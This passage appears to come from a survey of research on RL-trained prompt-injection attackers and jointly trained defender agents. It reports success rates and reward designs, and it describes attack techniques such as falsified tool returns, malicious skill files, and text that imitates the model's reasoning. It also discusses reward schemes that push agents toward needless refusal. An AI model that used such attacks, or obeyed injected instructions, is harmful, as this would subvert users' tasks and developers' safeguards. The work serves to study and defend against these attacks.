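How much the attacker gained from practicing on intermediate victims depended almost entirely on which victims were used. Practice against GPT-4o-mini was almost useless, because the attacker still had almost no successes to learn from when it moved on to Luna.

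If every attempt against Terra had an independent 18.3% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 87% of the time, not 45%. Attempts must therefore fail consistently in some cases and succeed easily in others.

The finished attacker also worked against six models it had never trained against. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 21.8% of cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 47.3% against GPT-6 Luna and 95.4% against DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also succeeded in 87.1% of cases against a Qwen model trained with SecOPD, the self-distillation defence mentioned in the previous section. AgentDyn's standard template never succeeded against the other five models, so they would have scored perfectly on a static test using that template.

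An attacker's training against one model can also carry over to a newer version. Further training against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 raised the attacker's success rate within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. The same attacker then reached 73.9% against Muse Spark 1.3 without additional training, although Meta had reported that the newer version was more resistant to injections.

### An attacker that alters a few results

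The attackers described so far are rewarded when the victim carries out a particular instruction. *Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards its attacker when the victim's task fails, so the attacker can succeed by falsifying results.

Evo-Attacker targets teams of cooperating agents. It can alter at most three of one agent's tool returns per run, so it has to choose when to attack. At each turn, it looks up similar attacks that worked before, decides whether to change the current return, and rewrites it if so. After the run, GRPO applies the same reward to all of these decisions.

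The victims in the coding tests used a code executor. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, a flat team solved 67.5% of problems without an attack and 38.6% with one. A hierarchical team's score fell from 71.9% to 46.5%. The average score across all the coding tests was 67.4% without an attack, 55.2% against an untrained version of the attacker and 40.9% against the trained one. Attackers did more damage on research and web tasks when Yan and colleagues let them alter more returns.

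This experiment is the closest of these to an attack on execution feedback. It's hard to say how much of the damage a more careful agent could have avoided, because an attacker that can rewrite a return can remove information the agent needs. The limit of three helps, since a suspicious agent could run its code again and might get an accurate result. The victims were also based on Qwen3-14B, so stronger agents could do considerably better.

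### A learning attacker that scored zero

In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested a much lighter attacker on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they used a web browser. The attacker failed in all 100 runs. Hand-written attacks on longer browser tasks also failed in all 140 attempts that Saban counted.

The attacker had only five attempts at each of ten combinations of task and attack per model. Unlike AutoInject, which is a trained model, it made random changes to the end of a hand-written text. No attempt earned a reward, so the attacker had no successes to build on. Ten combinations are also too few to rule out a substantial success rate, and Saban warns against concluding that attackers trained by RL can't succeed. The result mainly shows that an attacker with few attempts achieves little against these models, which agrees with the zeros in the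 curriculum experiment.

The same two models did much worse in a coding harness. Saban hid hand-written attacks in skill files, documents that tell an agent how to do a type of task. The best attack succeeded in all 40 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Saban infers that developers have trained these models to resist injections in web pages but not in coding harnesses. Another possible reason is that skill files, like the rule files discussed earlier, are supposed to give the agent instructions, while web pages aren't.

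An attack success rate that a developer reports for one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. Saban quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the safety report published with the model. It reports that repeated injection attempts in a browser succeeded 1.29% of the time, compared with 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was much more vulnerable to injections in skill files than the 1.29% would suggest.

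### Rewarding the defender

In joint training, the attacker and the defender both learn. The attacker writes text, and the defender attempts the user's task with that text in its context. Separate checks determine whether the defender completed the task and whether it took the action the text was meant to trigger. Each model receives its own reward, and RL updates it on the tokens it wrote, so each faces an updated opponent in the next round.

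The defender's reward has to cover both the attack and the task. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, use

*R* = *R*_task − *R*_injected

where *R*_task measures how far the agent completed its user's request and *R*_injected how far it completed the attacker's. Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and obeys 30% of injections. It earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. With only the second term, it would earn −0.3, and an agent that refused to do anything would earn 0, the highest score possible. Training would then favour refusing everything. With both terms, the agent that refuses everything still earns 0, but one that completes its task safely earns 1.

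Two methods described below, AgentSafeEvo and CoER, use similar rewards. If every score is all or nothing, they compare as follows:

| What the agent does | ToolHazard | AgentSafeEvo | CoER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the task and ignores the injection | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Does neither | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Completes the task and obeys the injection | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Fails the task and obeys the injection | −1 | −2 | −1 |

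The AgentSafeEvo rewards are exactly twice the ToolHazard ones. GRPO would treat the two as the same, since it divides by the standard deviation.

If the agent fixes the leap-year bug but also adds the attacker's smiley to the README, ToolHazard scores this the same as doing nothing, while CoER scores it as badly as a complete failure. CoER's reward therefore makes refusing worthwhile when the agent is likely enough to obey the injection. An agent that always completes its task but obeys the injection with probability *p* gets an average reward of 1 − 2*p*, which is below the −0.2 for refusing once *p* exceeds 60%. This incentive to refuse is sensible when the attacker wants a password, but excessive when the request is as harmless as a smiley.

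ToolHazard's own attacker doesn't learn. A language model finds places in a simulated environment where an outsider could write, then presents its instruction in one of six fixed ways. Mou and colleagues fine-tuned two models on successful transcripts, then trained them by GRPO with the reward above. They tested them in new simulated environments and on AgentDojo:

| Model | Attack success, new environments | Attack success, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, new environments | Tasks completed, AgentDojo |
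|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 25.1% | 14.2% | 38.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 22.8% | 7.2% | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 36.1% | 29.2% | 67.6% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 18.1% | 18.3% | 75.9% | 52.1% |

The agents completed more of their tasks after training, so they didn't learn to refuse everything. Their resistance to injections improved less, and the larger model still followed about 18% of them. Because the attacks were static, these figures are weak evidence of how the agents would perform against an attacker that learns.

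### Three methods of joint training

ARLAS (2025), an early method for training attacker and defender agents together, uses web tasks. The attacker inserts instructions into the pages that the defender reads, and the defender also trains against older versions of the attacker. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentSafeEvo* that an attacker limited to supplied web tasks can't create new kinds of task.

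The attacker in AgentSafeEvo writes the whole situation: the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and what the tools return. It covers six kinds of attack, including injected instructions, malicious tool descriptions and misinformation. Because writing a coherent task is difficult, the attacker first learns from about 20,000 examples. It then writes several tasks from the same starting idea, and the defender attempts each one several times. The attacker's reward for a task is

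*R*_attacker = −(the defender's average reward)

This formula gives the attacker a high reward for impossible tasks. The defender learns nothing from them because all its attempts earn the same low reward. Wang and colleagues therefore give more weight to tasks on which the defender's rewards vary. This weighting resembles the limit in reward-preserving attacks, which keeps the goal achievable, but it doesn't prevent the attacker from writing impossible tasks.

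Wang and colleagues report that the training made the defender, an 8-billion-parameter model, more robust and improved its general performance. They also found that the attacker became better at attacking much larger models. A language model that judged safety and task completion during training provided some of the scores, so an attacker could also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can change text only at certain points in the tool returns, but it can inject several times in one run and observes what the defender does after each attempt. If the defender ignores one instruction, the attacker can try a different one in the next return. Programs check the outcome, rather than a judge that could be fooled.

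Both sides in CoER also train against older versions of their opponent. Otherwise, the defender could forget how to resist an old attack while learning to stop a new one. Zhang and colleagues then use supervised fine-tuning to train the defender on 5,760 transcripts from two stronger models. They run the trained attackers against these models and keep the runs in which the models completed the task and resisted the attack, along with some successful runs in which no attack was triggered.

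The defender was Qwen3.5-9B. The test attacker adapted its text within each run, but its weights stayed fixed:

| Training | Tasks completed without an attack | Adaptive attack success | Tasks completed safely under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| RL against fixed templates | 75.6% | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Joint RL, current opponents only | 80.0% | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Joint RL with older opponents | 79.2% | 25.8% | 54.8% |
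| Joint RL, then fine-tuning (CoER) | 80.5% | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Joint RL improved on fixed templates by only about five percentage points, and older opponents accounted for less than half of that. Fine-tuning then nearly eliminated successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that good transcripts show the model which actions to take, whereas the reward only scores the end of a run. In a controlled comparison, fine-tuning worked best when it started from the jointly trained defender and used transcripts collected against the trained attackers. Joint training therefore seems to have been useful partly because it produced good examples.

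The 0.2% figure may not hold for an attacker that trains against the finished defender, because such an attacker could find new weaknesses. Several Go programs passed tests against old attackers and then lost to new ones.

### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI has applied joint training on a much larger scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker in *GPT-Red* starting from GPT-5.5, with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for the RL training of its recent GPT-5 models. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

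GPT-Red trained on tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models useful skills, including web search, email, function calling and coding. A round of training works as follows:

1. The system chooses a task, a defender and a place for the attack, usually one tool return or a few files. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as running untrusted code or deleting a directory.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack in a file and tries it out with a special tool. The tool runs the defender and returns what it did, often with the probabilities of its tokens. GPT-Red can revise and test the attack repeatedly.
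3. GPT-Red submits its final version. Automatic checks give it zero reward if it broke the rules, for example by changing text that a real attacker couldn't control.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in its context.
5. GPT-Red earns reward if the defender takes the attacker's action. The defender earns reward for ignoring the attack and completing the original task.
6. RL updates both models.

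In an experiment with an untrained attacker, testing and revising an attack over successive attempts worked better than making the same number of independent attempts. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those that trained against an untrained one, even when the untrained attacker could test its drafts.

When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In an early run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one didn't always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to adapt to the defender it faced.

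The attacker's methods grew more complex during training. At first it simply told the defender to ignore its instructions, but later attacks included text that imitated the defender's private reasoning. Defenders sometimes continued from this text as if they had written it. This fits the theory of role confusion, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently found the same kind of attack.

GPT-Red also worked outside its training tasks. In scenarios from the public competition described earlier, it found more successful attacks on GPT-5.1 than human participants had. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new product to sell cheaply and cancel another customer's order.

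### What GPT-Red did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks in the RL training of GPT-5.6, and used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train its models from GPT-5.2 onwards. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held back one dataset from each type of task and left agentic coding out of the injection training.

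GPT-5.6 did better than earlier OpenAI models in every test of injected text. In the competition scenarios, new attacks by GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that human participants wrote for the original competition, although those attacks were static and aimed at older models. When an attack in a chat imitated the model's reasoning, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

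On the hardest tests, which used held-back attacks, datasets and coding tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. Some of the failures come from ambiguous tasks and scoring errors, but Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved. The model's injection training didn't include coding, so the coding result shows that some resistance carried over from other kinds of task, but not how robust the model would be if coding had been included.

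In one of their examples, the attacker tampered with execution feedback. An agent was building a web interface and ran the project's tests and checks. The attacker replaced the output with a fake error message about a required step missing from the check script. That step would have downloaded and run the attacker's program. GPT-5.5 added the step and ran the checks again, while GPT-5.6 ran the real checking tool directly, without the step, and went on to build the project. GPT-5.6 responded as one would want, since it kept testing its work without following the suspicious advice. A single example can't establish how often this happens.

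The curriculum experiment is a useful outside test of GPT-5.6. A single attempt by a 4-billion-parameter attacker succeeded 18.3% of the time against the Terra variant and 69.6% against the Luna variant, compared with 4% in OpenAI's exercise. The tests used different tasks, and Terra and Luna ran at medium reasoning effort rather than the roughly high effort OpenAI used. The two variants may also be less robust than the version OpenAI tested. Still, the results show that OpenAI's training did not protect the whole GPT-5.6 family against other learned attackers.

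Static attacks had failed completely against these two variants, as had attackers trained directly against them. OpenAI's training therefore made successful attacks much harder to find, but a patient attacker could still find them.

### Cycling and cost

Two models that train against each other, as in ATLA, can cycle through the same tactics without improving if each loses the ability to handle tactics its opponent used earlier.

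In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues looked for such cycles by testing saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against almost every defender, old or new, so the attacker was making real progress. An attacker trained alone against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but did worse against others. The test covered tasks in which a chat message tries to override the model's instructions. Cycles might be more common in long agent tasks with more ways to attack.

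Attacking takes fewer resources than defending. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on a major round of RL for a commercial model. Yin, Jin and colleagues trained a small open model on one part of a public benchmark, with only ordinary access to the victims, and their attacker worked on newer models without additional training. An attacker can also choose the tasks on which the victim is weakest, so a defender has to resist attacks on every task.

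OpenAI hopes this training will justify the resources it takes, because each more robust model gives the next attacker a harder opponent to learn from. The gain in robustness from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 supports this, but the models also changed for the better in other ways, and later attackers might still improve faster than later defenders.

### Training against false execution feedback

Most of this training uses malicious instructions placed in emails, web pages and application data, and seldom in test results or program output. GPT-Red could insert text into such output during its own training, but Wallace and colleagues excluded agentic coding from GPT-5.6's injection training so they could use it as a test.

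Falsified tool returns are rarer still. GPT-Red and CoER reward the attacker when the defender takes a particular action, so a false test result such as "42 passed" could earn a reward only if it led to that action. AgentSafeEvo includes misinformation among its attacks, but its attacker invents tool returns for simulated tasks, so there is no real program output for them to contradict.

GPT-Red lets its attacker alter only one return, so it also doesn't cover a compromised test runner, which could falsify every run. The attacker can't change privileged instruction files such as AGENTS.md either. That rule is reasonable for a file the user wrote, but some harnesses have loaded such files from pull requests that hadn't been accepted.

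The parts needed for joint training on false feedback already exist. Evo-Attacker shows how to reward an attacker for making a coding task fail while limiting how many returns it may alter. For the defender, the task term in ToolHazard's reward penalises an agent that submits a broken fix because it believed a false result. If only a few returns were altered, the agent could often find the truth by running another test, and it would be rewarded for checking. However, the limit would have to vary during training so that the agent couldn't learn to rely on it.
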